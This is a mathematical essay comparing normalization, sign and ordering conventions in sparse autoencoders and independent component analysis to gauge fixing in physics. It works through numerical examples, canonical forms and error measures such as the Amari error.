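# Normalization and sign conventions in sparse dictionaries as gauge fixing

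## What can be changed in a sparse dictionary without changing what it represents?

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions, called atoms. It represents each item in a dataset as a sum of a few of these atoms, each multiplied by a coefficient. Engineers have used sparse dictionaries to process images, and neuroscientists have used them to model how the brain codes sights and sounds. More recently, researchers have fitted them to the internal activity of language models, hoping that individual atoms match individual concepts that a model uses.

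A sparse dictionary can represent the same vector in more than one way. Doubling a coefficient and halving its atom leaves the sum unchanged, as does changing the sign of both. Fitting a dictionary therefore requires conventions, such as giving every atom length one or allowing no negative coefficients. Physicists also have many equivalent descriptions to choose from in electromagnetism, and they call choosing one gauge fixing. The comparison matters because researchers rely on a description that depends on the chosen convention when they report how large a feature is, how often it occurs, and whether it has a positive and a negative end.

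### The model in two versions

Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the older version with two people who speak in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, with weights that depend on the distances, and the task is to recover the voices when nobody knows the weights. Let the vector x hold the recordings at one moment. Each voice is a source with value zᵢ at that moment, and its atom dᵢ lists how strongly it reaches each microphone. With b for the average recording, the model is

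x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Independent component analysis estimates the atoms and the sources together, assuming that the sources are statistically independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. The basic version has as many sources as microphones, so once the method has found the atoms, it can recover the sources with a linear formula.

A sparse autoencoder fits the same sum to the activations of another neural network. Now x might be the vector of numbers that a language model computes at one layer for one word, and the equality becomes approximate. The stock of atoms is usually much larger than the number of dimensions of x, so inverting a matrix no longer yields the coefficients. An encoder computes them instead:

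zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

ReLU(t) equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. A latent consists of the encoder row eᵢ, the encoder bias cᵢ, the activation zᵢ and the atom dᵢ, a column of the decoder matrix. The latent contributes the vector zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction. A latent differs from a feature, which is the property of the network that researchers hope the latent captures.

In the standard form that Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, set out, training minimises two terms averaged over the data:

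‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction x̂, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) drops the encoder and lets the activations be any nonnegative numbers. This helps separate the effects of the sum and the penalty from those of the encoder.

### Four changes that keep the sum

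Two latents in two dimensions are enough to show what is free. Let b = (1, 0), and let the latents have these parameters:

| Latent | Encoder row | Encoder bias | Atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1) | 1 | (3, 4) |
| 2 | (4, −3) | −4 | (1, 1) |

For the input x = (10, 11), the first activation is −10 + 11 + 1 = 2 and the second is 40 − 33 − 4 = 3. The reconstruction is exact: 2(3, 4) + 3(1, 1) + (1, 0) = (10, 11).

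The order of the latents is arbitrary because addition gives the same result in any order. Swapping two latents means swapping their encoder rows, encoder biases and atoms together. Hyvärinen and Oja express this with a permutation matrix P, which reorders the sources, and its inverse, which reorders the atoms, so that the two cancel. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that any such reordering leaves a sparse autoencoder's training objective unchanged. The proof requires an activation function that treats all latents alike, such as ReLU or a rule that keeps only the k largest activations and breaks ties consistently. A label such as "latent 4,017" therefore identifies a latent only within one trained dictionary.

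Scale is also free, because multiplying z₁ by any α > 0 and dividing d₁ by α leaves their product unchanged. With α = 5, the activation becomes 10, the atom becomes the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), and the contribution is still (6, 8). Multiplying the latent's encoder row and bias by 5 produces the new activation, since −50 + 55 + 5 = 10. This works on every input, including those where the latent is off, because ReLU(αt) = α ReLU(t) for every positive α. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (2026) states that, for ReLU autoencoders without biases, these rescalings, with one factor for each hidden unit, and the reorderings together make up the symmetry group. Sweeney notes that GELU and SiLU, two smoother relatives of ReLU, generally lack this scaling property.

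The encoder weights, the atom and the activation thus share one scale. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to neural networks that solve physics equations, calls this a "three-way degeneracy". Researchers often intervene on a network by raising one activation. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that raising an activation by one need not be an equal intervention in two dictionaries. In the example, raising z₁ by one moves the reconstruction a distance of 5 under the first description and 1 under the second.

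Flipping the signs of both a coefficient and its dictionary vector also leaves the sum unchanged, since −2 times (−3, −4) is again (6, 8). Independent component analysis allows this because its encoder is linear, and flipping the signs of an encoder row and its bias flips the sign of the output. When Hyvärinen and Oja separate two mixed signals to illustrate the method, the estimated signals have reversed signs, which they say has no significance.

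With a ReLU, flipping the signs changes the reconstruction. The reversed encoder has row (1, −1) and bias −1, so for x = (10, 11) it computes −2, which the ReLU sets to 0. This removes the contribution (6, 8) and leaves a reconstruction of (4, 3). On the input (0, −2), where the original latent is off, the reversed latent has activation 1 and contributes (−3, −4). The reversed latent is active on inputs where the original is off, so it is a different latent rather than another description of the same one.

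Sweeney states that a sign flip in an ordinary network layer requires an odd activation function, one with f(−t) = −f(t). The function tanh is odd, and Sweeney cites a 1992 proof by Sussmann that the units of an irreducible tanh network with a single hidden layer are determined up to order and sign. Tanh networks have the sign freedom but not the scale freedom, and ReLU networks have the reverse. Gated layers, which multiply a nonlinear on-off signal by a separate linear signal, also allow the sign flip because the sign can act on the linear branch alone. Whether the sign freedom is present therefore depends on how the coefficients are computed and cannot be determined from the sum alone.

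The last of the four changes moves the zero point of an activation. If we add 1 to z₁ on every input and subtract d₁ from b, then b becomes (−2, −4), and the sum 3(3, 4) + 3(1, 1) + (−2, −4) is still (10, 11). Hyvärinen and Oja rely on this freedom when they assume, without loss of generality, that every source has mean zero.

Changing the bias of a ReLU encoder reproduces the upward shift exactly only when the value inside the ReLU is never negative on the data. For example, raising the bias from 1 to 2 gives the required activation of 3 on the input (10, 11), but on (0, −2) it gives 0 where the shift requires 1. For any latent that doesn't meet this condition, the constant would have to be added after the ReLU, and the standard encoder has no parameter for that. This problem doesn't arise in Dorrell's version without an encoder, because an upward shift keeps all activations nonnegative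 and the free bias absorbs it.

Mixing the latents also keeps the sum, but unlike reordering, rescaling, flipping and shifting, it blends one latent with another. If we replace the activations by z₁ + z₂ and z₂, and the atoms by d₁ and d₂ − d₁, then 5(3, 4) + 3(−2, −3) + (1, 0) is still (10, 11). Any other invertible mixing of the latents would also keep the sum. Only further demands on the coefficients, such as sparsity, exclude these mixtures. The input (3, 2) activates only latent 2 in the original dictionary but both latents in the mixed one, so the mixture is less sparse. Zhao (2026) makes this point about rotations in *From Approximation to Emergence*, noting that sparsity removes much of the freedom to rotate the coefficients among themselves, while column order and, without a further convention, scale remain free. Independent component analysis instead excludes mixtures by assuming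 independence, but this doesn't work for Gaussian sources, because their rotated mixtures are just as independent as the originals.

### Gauge freedom, gauge fixing and invariants

The electrostatic potential is the simplest physical example of a description with surplus content. It assigns each point in space an energy per unit of charge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) explains, the force on a charge depends only on how the potential changes from place to place. Adding 100 volts everywhere therefore changes no force, and a battery with terminals at 100 and 109 volts is the same as one with terminals at 0 and 9. James Clerk Maxwell illustrated this with an experiment by Michael Faraday. Charging the outside of a closed metal vessel also raises the potential of everything inside, but nothing happens to the objects there.

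A gauge freedom is a change of description that leaves everything described the same, such as adding a constant to the electric potential at every point. Gauge fixing is a rule that picks one description from each set of equivalent ones, such as setting the Earth to zero volts. An invariant is a quantity that is the same in all equivalent descriptions, such as the 9-volt difference between a battery's terminals.

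A sparse dictionary's reconstruction and its set of unsigned directions are invariant under all four changes. The unsigned directions are the lines through the origin on which the atoms lie. For example, (3, 4), (0.6, 0.8) and (−3, −4) all lie on the same line. Where a ReLU rules out the sign flip, the signed directions are invariant too. An atom's length and its position in the list are never invariant.

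Rescaling or a sign flip leaves the contribution z₁d₁ at (6, 8), and reordering only moves it to another place in the sum. The shift changes it from (6, 8) to (9, 12), and the bias makes up the difference. The difference between a latent's contributions on two inputs stays the same under the shift, just as the voltage between two points doesn't depend on where zero is set. Anyone who treats single contributions as invariants has therefore already fixed the zero of the activations. In a ReLU autoencoder, the obvious choice of zero is the state in which the latent is off.

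Some invariants involve the encoder, such as the inner product of a latent's encoder row with its atom, which Brzozowski and Chung use. Rescaling multiplies one and divides the other by the same factor, so their inner product stays the same. For latent 1, it is −3 + 4 = 1 both in the original description and after the rescaling by 5. They motivate this measure with a toy case that has one latent, no biases and a single data point x in the plane. Perfect reconstruction requires x = ReLU(e · x)d, so x is a positive multiple of d, and substituting that multiple back gives e · d = 1. In trained autoencoders the value varies between latents, and they report a correlation of 0.65 between it and how closely an atom matches one in a second autoencoder. Rescaling cannot produce this correlation, but something other than the latent's quality might.

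Fixing a gauge can also turn a quantity that depends on convention into an invariant one. The activation of latent 1 is 2 or 10 depending on the scale of its atom. If atoms must have length one, the activation is 10, the length of the latent's contribution (6, 8), which rescaling doesn't change. Wallace (2024), in *Gauge Invariance through Gauge Fixing*, argues for the same conclusion in physics, that a description within one specific gauge is itself gauge-invariant.

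Sweeney also uses the word gauge in a related sense, for the coordinates of the neural network under study. Two copies of a language model can compute the same function even though coordinate 17 in one is minus coordinate 203 in the other. Relabelling the coordinates of x in this way, and those of the encoder rows, the atoms and b to match, leaves every activation the same. Swapping the two coordinates in the example turns x into (11, 10) and the first encoder row into (1, −1), and z₁ is still 2. This relabelling changes how the data is written down, whereas the four changes above leave the data alone and alter the dictionary.

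### A freedom of the reconstruction may not be a freedom of training

So far only the sum had to stay the same. Training also minimizes the penalty, which the four changes affect differently. Before any change, the activations on the input (10, 11) add up to 5. The table uses absolute values so it also covers dictionaries with signed coefficients.

| Change to latent 1 | Change to the encoder | Possible with a ReLU? | Sum of absolute activations (5 before) |
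|---|---|---|---|
| Swap it with latent 2 | Swap rows and biases | Yes | 5 |
| Multiply z₁ by 5, divide d₁ by 5 | Multiply row and bias by 5 | Yes | 13 |
| Flip the signs of z₁ and d₁ | Reverse row and bias | No | 5 |
| Add 1 to z₁, subtract d₁ from b | Add 1 after the ReLU | Not in general | 6 |

Reordering the atoms changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty, and neither does flipping signs where coefficients may be negative. Rescaling preserves the reconstruction but changes the penalty. Brzozowski and Chung observe that the penalty can be made arbitrarily small by shrinking the activations and enlarging the atoms. If every activation is divided by 100 and every atom multiplied by 100, the reconstruction stays the same and the sum in the penalty falls from 5 to 0.05. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) concludes that a sparsity penalty loses its purpose when nothing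 restrains the decoder weights. Designers therefore either fix the atoms' length or include it in the penalty.

Similarly, Dorrell finds that shifting the mean of the activations changes the penalty on activity but not the reconstruction error or any penalty on the weights. In the example, the shift raises the activity penalty by 1 on every input, including those where latent 1 was off. The activity penalty therefore determines the zero point, which reconstruction alone would leave open.

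Which freedoms exist depends on the objective as well as the architecture. If the penalty counted active latents instead of summing their activations, the rescaling would become a freedom of the whole objective, because multiplying an activation by 5 does not change whether it is zero. Shifting would still increase the penalty, since it turns a latent that is usually off into one that is always on.

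A convention that fixes a freedom of the whole objective only selects among descriptions that score equally well. Fixing a freedom that the penalty does not share can change which atoms training finds. With a penalty on activations, the contribution (6, 8) incurs a penalty of 2 when its atom has length 5 and 10 when its atom has length 1. If a rule gave some atoms length 5 and others length 1, the penalty on some contributions would be one fifth of the penalty on others of equal size.

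Training can favour some scales over others even when rescaling leaves the objective unchanged. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* examines the squared length of the atom minus the squared length of the encoder row for each hidden unit of a ReLU autoencoder. Rescaling changes this difference, so it distinguishes between equivalent descriptions of the same network. Training in infinitely small steps would keep the difference constant, but in the experiments, ordinary stochastic gradient descent drove the networks towards longer atoms and shorter encoder rows. A researcher who found that imbalance in a network of this kind would therefore learn something about the training procedure, but little about the data.

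### Where the analogy with physics is loose

Adding one constant to the potential everywhere is a global change. The changes to a dictionary are also global, because α is a single number for each latent, the same on every input. Gauge theories in the full sense also allow changes that vary from point to point. In Hermann Weyl's 1918 theory, for which he developed the idea of gauge, one may choose the unit of length separately at every point of spacetime, so a change of gauge is a function on spacetime. A dictionary has no counterpart to this, because if α varied from input to input, the atom dᵢ/α would have to vary too, and there would no longer be one dictionary for the whole dataset. The possible changes to an autoencoder with m latents are therefore a reordering of the latents and, for each latent, at most one change of scale, one of sign and one of offset.

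Physicists have also used local invariance to construct theories, including those of the weak and strong nuclear forces, and nothing in a dictionary has a comparable use. A dictionary's freedoms arise because a contribution is a product of two factors, a sum has no preferred order, and a constant can move between a term and the bias. There is also no settled list of what must stay the same when a dictionary is changed. Adding a constant to the electric potential everywhere leaves every force unchanged, whereas rescaling a latent preserves the reconstruction but can alter the penalty. Whether the rescaling counts as a gauge freedom depends on whether the penalty must also be preserved.

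## How does independent component analysis fix scale, sign and order?

Two sources are independent when knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the other. Rescaling a source, reversing its sign or changing its place in the list doesn't affect independence. It therefore cannot determine scale, sign or order, and researchers have used several conventions to fix them.

### What independence determines

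With all averages subtracted, the model in matrix form is x = As, where x is the data, the columns of A are the atoms, and s holds the source values. Suppose that A is square and invertible, and that a second description x = A′s′ fits the same data. Then s′ = Cs, where C = A′⁻¹A. The freedom in choosing A and s depends on which matrices C keep the sources independent.

If we rescale every source in both descriptions to variance one, s and s′ both have the identity I as their covariance matrix. The covariance matrix of s′ is also CCᵀ, so CCᵀ = I. This makes C a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Correlations cannot narrow the choice further, because any rotation of uncorrelated sources with equal variance leaves them uncorrelated. *An introduction to independent component analysis* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, 2000) illustrates this by mixing a sine wave with a block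 wave. Principal component analysis, which only removes correlations, returns two uncorrelated signals that are still mixtures of the waves.

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of numbers that equals (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0) with equal probability. The numbers are uncorrelated, but whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero, so they are not independent. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees keeps the numbers uncorrelated and makes them independent, with each equal to 0.71 or −0.71 with equal probability.

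Starck (2025), in *Estimation of Independent Component Analysis Systems*, derives the general result from a theorem of Darmois and Skitovich. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, any variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. A non-Gaussian source can therefore enter only one of the new sources, so its column of C has a single nonzero entry. If one source is Gaussian, the condition CCᵀ = I ensures that its column also has a single nonzero entry. At unit variance, C can then only reorder the sources and flip their signs. Undoing the initial rescaling gives C = PΛ, where P reorders the sources and the diagonal matrix Λ multiplies each by a nonzero number. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) proves the result in the same two steps, using a theorem from Pierre Comon's *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994).

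When A is not square, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) first deletes atoms of length zero, moves constant sources into the average, and merges sources whose atoms lie on the same line, since the data depend only on their combined contribution. If two descriptions of the same data have been simplified this way, any atom in one that is not parallel to an atom in the other must belong to a Gaussian source.

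The search for the sources cannot settle scale, sign or order either. Algorithms in Comon's framework maximize a contrast function, which measures how independent the estimated sources are. Geelon So's 2022 slides on Comon's paper require, as part of the definition, that reordering or rescaling the components leave the contrast unchanged. Rescaling therefore leaves the whole objective unchanged, unlike in a sparse autoencoder.

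### Scale

Hyvärinen and Oja give every source variance one, which they consider the most natural choice for random variables. The length of an atom then measures how strongly its source appears in the data. Starck instead gives every atom length one, so the variance of the source measures this strength. Under both conventions, a source's standard deviation times the length of its atom is the root-mean-square length of its contribution to the data.

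Fixing the sources to unit variance and fixing the atoms to unit length give different results when the data change. Suppose one of the two speakers talks twice as loudly in a second recording, without moving. With unit-variance sources, the speaker's atom doubles in length, although nothing has changed between the speaker and the microphones. With unit-length atoms, the atom stays the same and the standard deviation of the voice doubles. Unit length also works for sources whose tails are so heavy that they have no finite variance.

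Unit variance also introduces an estimation error, because researchers have to estimate the variance from a sample. In *On asymptotics of ICA estimators and their performance indices* (2012), Ilmonen, Nordhausen and colleagues calculate this error for three sources: a heavy-tailed Laplace distribution, a logistic distribution and a bounded beta distribution. Multiplied by the sample size, the variance of the error in scale approaches 1.25, 0.80 and 0.33 respectively. The error is the same for every method they compare, because all the methods standardize with the ordinary covariance matrix. Ilmonen and colleagues therefore leave scale errors out when they compare how well the methods separate sources.

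Another convention, which Ilmonen and colleagues also describe, rescales the atoms so that the diagonal entries of A all equal one. This fixes both scale and sign. It works badly when a diagonal entry is close to zero, because the rescaling then multiplies the atom's other entries by a very large factor.

### Sign

Neither unit variance nor unit length determines the sign. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that non-Gaussianity has two maxima for each source, one at the source and one at its negative. An algorithm's starting point determines which one it reaches. The sign matters when interpreting the polarity of a component in an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

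De Lathauwer and colleagues choose the sign that makes the entry with the largest absolute value in each atom positive. In two dimensions, Starck keeps the angle of each atom between 0 and 180 degrees, which makes its second entry positive. Ilmonen and colleagues mention a rule that instead requires each source to have positive skewness, so that the longer tail of its distribution lies on the positive side. That rule cannot fix the sign of symmetric sources such as the sine wave and the block wave.

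### Order

Independent sources are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance of the data add up, and many researchers sort sources by the share that each explains. In the example of De Lathauwer and colleagues, the atoms are (−0.25, 1.30) for the sine wave and (−1.30, −1.25) for the block wave. Both waves have variance one, so each contributes the squared length of its atom, which is 1.75 for the sine wave and 3.25 for the block wave. The block wave comes first because it explains 65% of the total variance of 5.

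Sorting by kurtosis can reverse this order. For a source with mean zero and variance one, kurtosis is the average fourth power minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for distributions with heavy tails and negative for flat ones. The sine wave has kurtosis −1.5 and the block wave −2, so the sine wave comes first in decreasing order. The two criteria measure different properties, but both are invariant under changes of scale and sign.

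Unlike kurtosis, variance explained depends on the units of the recordings. If the first sensor in the example recorded at a tenth of its gain, the squared lengths would be 1.69 for the sine wave and 1.58 for the block wave, and the sine wave would move to first place. Whitening, the most common preprocessing step, rescales and rotates the data so that its covariance matrix is the identity. In whitened data, the atoms of unit-variance sources all have length one, so every source explains the same amount of variance. Sorting by variance explained therefore requires going back to the original units.

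Some methods order the components as part of their definition. *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (2014) describes invariant coordinate selection, which uses two matrices that measure the spread of the data in different ways. It looks for coordinates in which one matrix is the identity and the other is diagonal, with decreasing diagonal entries. If the two matrices are the covariance matrix and one built from fourth moments, independent sources are sorted by decreasing kurtosis.

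In a causal model, the order of the sources can carry information. *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (2012) assumes that each observed variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus its own disturbance, with no causal loops. Suppose x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = 2x₁ + s₂. The unmixing matrix, which computes the sources from the data, has rows (1, 0) and (−2, 1). Swapping the rows puts a zero on the diagonal, which would mean that one variable does not contain its own disturbance. The paper proves that, if the estimates are exact, only one order of the rows avoids zeros on the diagonal. This order depends on the causal assumptions and is wrong if they are wrong.

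### Comon's canonical form

Comon's paper gives a canonical form that fixes scale, sign and order together. As So presents it, the basic definition of independent component analysis factors the covariance matrix of the data into AΣAᵀ, where Σ is diagonal and holds the variances of the sources, and requires the sources to be as independent as possible. Any rescaling or reordering of a solution is another solution. Comon makes the solution unique by also requiring atoms of length one, variances in decreasing order, and a positive largest entry in each atom.

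| Canonical form | Scale | Sign | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comon | Atoms of length one | Largest entry of the atom positive | Decreasing source variance |
| De Lathauwer and colleagues | Sources of variance one | Largest entry of the atom positive | Decreasing atom length |
| Ilmonen and colleagues | Sources of variance one | Positive skewness | Decreasing kurtosis |
| Starck, two dimensions | Atoms of length one | Angle between 0 and 180 degrees | Increasing angle |

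The forms of Comon and of De Lathauwer and colleagues always agree on order and sign. They agree on order because source variance for unit-length atoms and squared atom length for unit-variance sources are both the variance explained. They agree on sign because an atom's largest entry stays the largest when the atom is rescaled. Starck presents his form as arbitrary, writing that without knowledge of the application, one may choose the normalization and the order for convenience.

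### Building the order into the search

Sorting usually happens after the algorithm has found the sources. Constrained independent component analysis, which Lu and Rajapakse introduced in 2001, instead makes the order part of the optimization. It uses Lagrange multipliers to make a chosen statistic decrease from each component to the next and to normalize the unmixing matrix.

Zarzoso, Comon and Phlypo, in *A Contrast Function for Independent Component Analysis without Permutation Ambiguity*, change the contrast function to a weighted sum of kurtoses, so that maximizing it also fixes the order of the sources. Take two sources with kurtosis 3 and 1. Their unweighted sum is 4 in either order. Rotating the sources by 45 degrees gives two mixtures with kurtosis 1, and the sum falls to 2. The unweighted sum therefore distinguishes the sources from the mixtures, but it doesn't depend on order.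 With weights 2 and 1, the sum is 7 if the source with kurtosis 3 comes first, 5 if it comes second, and 3 for the rotated pair. The weighted sum doesn't meet the usual definition of a contrast, because reordering the components changes its value.

Repeated runs of standard ICA algorithms can give different results, partly because the order of the components varies and partly because the search gets stuck in local optima. Matsuda and Yamaguchi's ordering ICA extends FastICA, a popular algorithm that maximizes non-Gaussianity, to extract the components in an order that is unique in theory. They tested it on EEG data in 2022 and found that it could give unique solutions for signals with large non-Gaussianity, a narrower result than the theoretical guarantee. Nearly Gaussian components all score close to zero on non-Gaussianity, so their order is probably the hardest to reproduce.

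The order in which an algorithm finds the sources can also affect how accurately it finds them, although relabeling them afterwards does not. One version of FastICA extracts sources one at a time and requires each to be uncorrelated with those before it. Ilmonen and colleagues calculate its accuracy on their Laplace, logistic and beta sources by adding up the limiting variances of the errors that mix one source with another. With the function tanh in the update rule, the total is 31.78 if the algorithm extracts the Laplace source first and the beta source last, and 50.74 in the reverse order. With a cubic function, the reverse order is slightly better, at 51.66 against 57.86. The starting point of the search determines the order, so an arbitrary choice of starting point can raise the total error variance by 60% when the function is tanh.

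### What happens near a tie

De Lathauwer and colleagues describe their canonical form as "generically" unique, meaning unique except in special cases such as exact ties. Exact ties are rare in measured data, but near ties are common, and a small change in the data can then change the description completely.

Requiring an atom's largest entry in absolute value to be positive can make its sign unstable when two entries of opposite sign are nearly equal in size. For example, an atom might be (0.71, −0.70) in one sample and (0.70, −0.71) in another, a rotation of less than one degree. The rule leaves the first atom unchanged but reverses the second to (−0.70, 0.71), which also flips the sign of the source on every input. Averaging the two atoms would then give (0.005, 0.005), almost zero, even though both samples show nearly the same line. A near tie is harmless when the two entries have the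 same sign. The block wave's atom, (−1.30, −1.25), becomes (1.30, 1.25) whichever entry is larger in absolute value.

Starck's rule avoids this problem but has a similar one elsewhere. An atom at 179 degrees comes last in the order. If it turns 2 degrees further, to 181 degrees, it leaves the permitted range, so the rule flips its sign and records it at 1 degree, which moves it from last place to first.

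No rule that depends only on the atom can avoid such jumps. If a horizontal atom turns gradually through 180 degrees, the line it lies on returns to where it started, but the atom points the other way. A rule that assigns one direction to each line must therefore switch direction somewhere along the way. Order has the same problem, because if a horizontal and a vertical atom turn together through 90 degrees, the pair of lines is the same as before but the atoms have changed places. Setting the sign by the source's skewness only moves the jump to the point where the skewness passes through zero.

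Sorting by kurtosis becomes unreliable when two kurtoses differ by less than their sampling error. Ilmonen and colleagues note that the order is undefined for sources with identical distributions, but that the sample values almost never tie. Software will therefore return an order even when it is no better than chance. The problem grows with the number of sources. If 100 sources have kurtoses spread between 0 and 10, neighbors differ by about 0.1 on average, and modest sampling errors will reorder many of them.

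Building the order into the contrast doesn't help much here. If the kurtoses in the weighted sum are 3 and 2.9, the two orders score 8.9 and 8.8, so a small error in the estimates can change which order scores higher.

If sorting is the last step, a near tie changes only the labels, not the contributions. A near tie does more harm in methods that use differences in kurtosis to separate the sources. Fourth-order blind identification (FOBI), an early method, compares the covariance matrix with the matrix of fourth moments. Ilmonen and colleagues show that the error from mixing two sources contains the factor 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ), where λᵢ and λⱼ are the sources' sorting values, so the method loses the ability to tell the sources apart as these values approach each other. In their example, the Laplace and logistic sources differ in kurtosis by 1.8, and their error variances are 26.71 and 24.38. For the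 Laplace and beta sources, which differ by 3.7, the variances are 5.07 and 4.43. Closeness is not the only influence, because the logistic and beta sources differ by just 1.9 but have variances of 8.78 and 8.51.

### Comparing solutions without a canonical form

When researchers test a method on simulated data, they know the true mixing matrix A and can multiply it by the estimated unmixing matrix W. The product G = WA shows how much of each true source enters each estimated source. If the estimate is perfect, G has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column, but it need not be the identity matrix, since the scale, sign and order of the sources may differ. An error measure should be zero for all such matrices.

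The most popular measure is the Amari error. For p sources, Ilmonen and colleagues write it as

(1/p) [Σᵢ (Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ| / maxⱼ |Gᵢⱼ|) + Σⱼ (Σᵢ |Gᵢⱼ| / maxᵢ |Gᵢⱼ|)] − 2

The error measure divides the sum of absolute values in each row of the matrix G by the largest absolute value in that row, and does the same for the columns. It then adds the average row term to the average column term and subtracts 2. If G has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.1, 1), the row terms are 1.2 and 1.1, the column terms are 1.1 and 1.2, and the error is 4.6/2 − 2 = 0.3. Flipping signs or reordering rows does not change the error, so the measure needs no convention for sign or order.

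The Amari error does depend on scale. If we multiply the second estimated source by 10, its row becomes (1, 10). The row terms stay the same, but the column terms become 2 and 1.02, and the error rises to 0.66 even though the separation is no worse. The documentation of Nathaniel Helwig's R package *ica* describes the error as invariant to rescaling, but this holds only for a perfect match, where the error is zero at any scale. Ilmonen and colleagues recommend standardizing the estimated sources first, and many researchers do this by scaling them to variance one.

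Ilmonen and colleagues propose a different measure, the minimum distance index. It is the smallest distance between G and the identity matrix over all rescalings, sign flips and reorderings of the estimated sources, divided by √(p − 1). The index is 0 for a perfect estimate and at most 1. In the example it is 0.22 both before and after the multiplication by 10. Finding the best order is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian method solves quickly. Researchers face the same problem when they match latents across autoencoders. Sobhani, Comon and colleagues (2022) note that ambiguities of order and scale also arise in tensor decomposition.

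The index still depends on the units in which the simulation records the true sources. If we record the second true source in units ten times as large, the second column of G grows by a factor of 10 and the index rises from 0.22 to 0.89. Ilmonen and colleagues considered also allowing free rescaling of the true sources, but found that this doesn't work. With two sources, the index would then be zero whenever one estimate is perfect, however badly the other is contaminated, because rescaling can make the contamination arbitrarily small.

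A measure can avoid this by accounting for the variances of the sources. De Lathauwer and colleagues use the signal-to-interference ratio, which divides the variance that the intended source contributes to an estimate by the variance that another source contributes. For the first estimate in the example, this is 1²/0.2² = 25 if both true sources have variance one. In the larger units, the entry 0.2 becomes 2, but the variance of the second source falls to 0.01, so the ratio is still 1/(2² × 0.01) = 25. The measure requires no convention for scale or sign, but we still have to match each estimate to its source.

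We can also compare the contributions directly. Starck multiplies each atom by the corresponding row of A⁻¹ to get a matrix that extracts one source's contribution from the data. For the atoms (3, 4) and (1, 1) from the earlier two-latent example, the row for (3, 4) is (−1, 1), and the matrix has rows (−3, 3) and (−4, 4). Multiplying this matrix by (9, 11), the example input minus its average, gives the contribution (6, 8). If we replace the atom (3, 4) by (−0.6, −0.8), its row becomes (5, −5) and the matrix stays the same. Starck's estimation criterion uses A only through these matrices, so its value doesn't depend on the scale, sign or order of the atoms.

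## Is the unit-norm decoder a free choice in a sparse autoencoder?

Independent component analysis can set the length of its atoms after finding the sources, because its objective does not depend on scale. Designers of sparse autoencoders usually set the length during training, most often by keeping every atom at length one. They call this a unit-norm decoder, because the atoms are the columns of the decoder matrix and "norm" means length. The penalty and the activation function determine whether a different rule would lead to a different dictionary.

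The plain L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the activations, requires some rule for the size of the atoms. Without one, shrinking the activations and enlarging the atoms to match can bring the penalty as close to zero as we like. This works for every dictionary, including one with hundreds of active latents on each input, so λ no longer affects which dictionary is best. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that the number of active latents stays the same while the penalty shrinks.

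An objective leaves scale free if its value never changes when we multiply each latent's activation by its own positive factor α, divide its atom by the same factor, and adjust the encoder to match. In that case, requiring unit-length atoms only picks one of many equally good descriptions.

### Three L1 penalties with the same optima

The unit-norm rule prevents the shrinking by forbidding every rescaling except α = 1. Any other shared length would work too. If all atoms had length 2, the activations would be half as large, and doubling λ would restore the same objective. The atoms need the same length so that contributions of equal size are penalized equally.

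Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a different remedy, in which atoms can have any length, but the penalty multiplies each activation by its atom's length. The penalty is then λ times the sum of zᵢ‖dᵢ‖, the lengths of the atoms' contributions to the reconstruction. Multiplying zᵢ by α > 0 and dividing dᵢ by α changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so the whole objective leaves each atom's scale free.

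A third option is to penalize the sum over latents of ‖dᵢ‖² + sᵢ², multiplied by λ/N, where sᵢ is the total activation of latent i over all N training inputs. This penalty does depend on scale. Latent 1 in the earlier example has an atom of length 5 and an activation of 2 on the input (10, 11). If that is the only input, the latent adds 25 + 4 = 29 to the sum. Dividing the atom by 5 and multiplying the activation by 5 changes this to 1 + 100 = 101.

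Dorrell proves that all three objectives nevertheless have the same optima up to scale. With E for the average squared error and a factor of 2 to make the sizes match, they are:

| Objective | Loss | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-norm | E + (2λ/N) Σ sᵢ | ‖dᵢ‖ = 1 |
| Weighted | E + (2λ/N) Σ ‖dᵢ‖sᵢ | None |
| Squared | E + (λ/N) Σ (‖dᵢ‖² + sᵢ²) | None |

The proof starts from the squared objective and looks for the best scale for each latent. Rescaling by α turns the latent's penalty into

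‖d‖²/α² + α²s² = (‖d‖/α − αs)² + 2‖d‖s

The squared bracket on the right is never negative, and it is zero when α² = ‖d‖/s, so the lowest penalty under rescaling is 2‖d‖s, which is the latent's weighted penalty. Since rescaling doesn't affect the error E, a dictionary at its best scale has the same loss under the squared objective as under the weighted one. The two objectives therefore have the same minimum loss over all dictionaries and, apart from scale, the same optimal dictionaries.

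The weighted loss is the same at every scale, so we can evaluate it at the scale where all atoms have length one. At that scale, ‖d‖s equals s, so the weighted loss equals the unit-norm loss.

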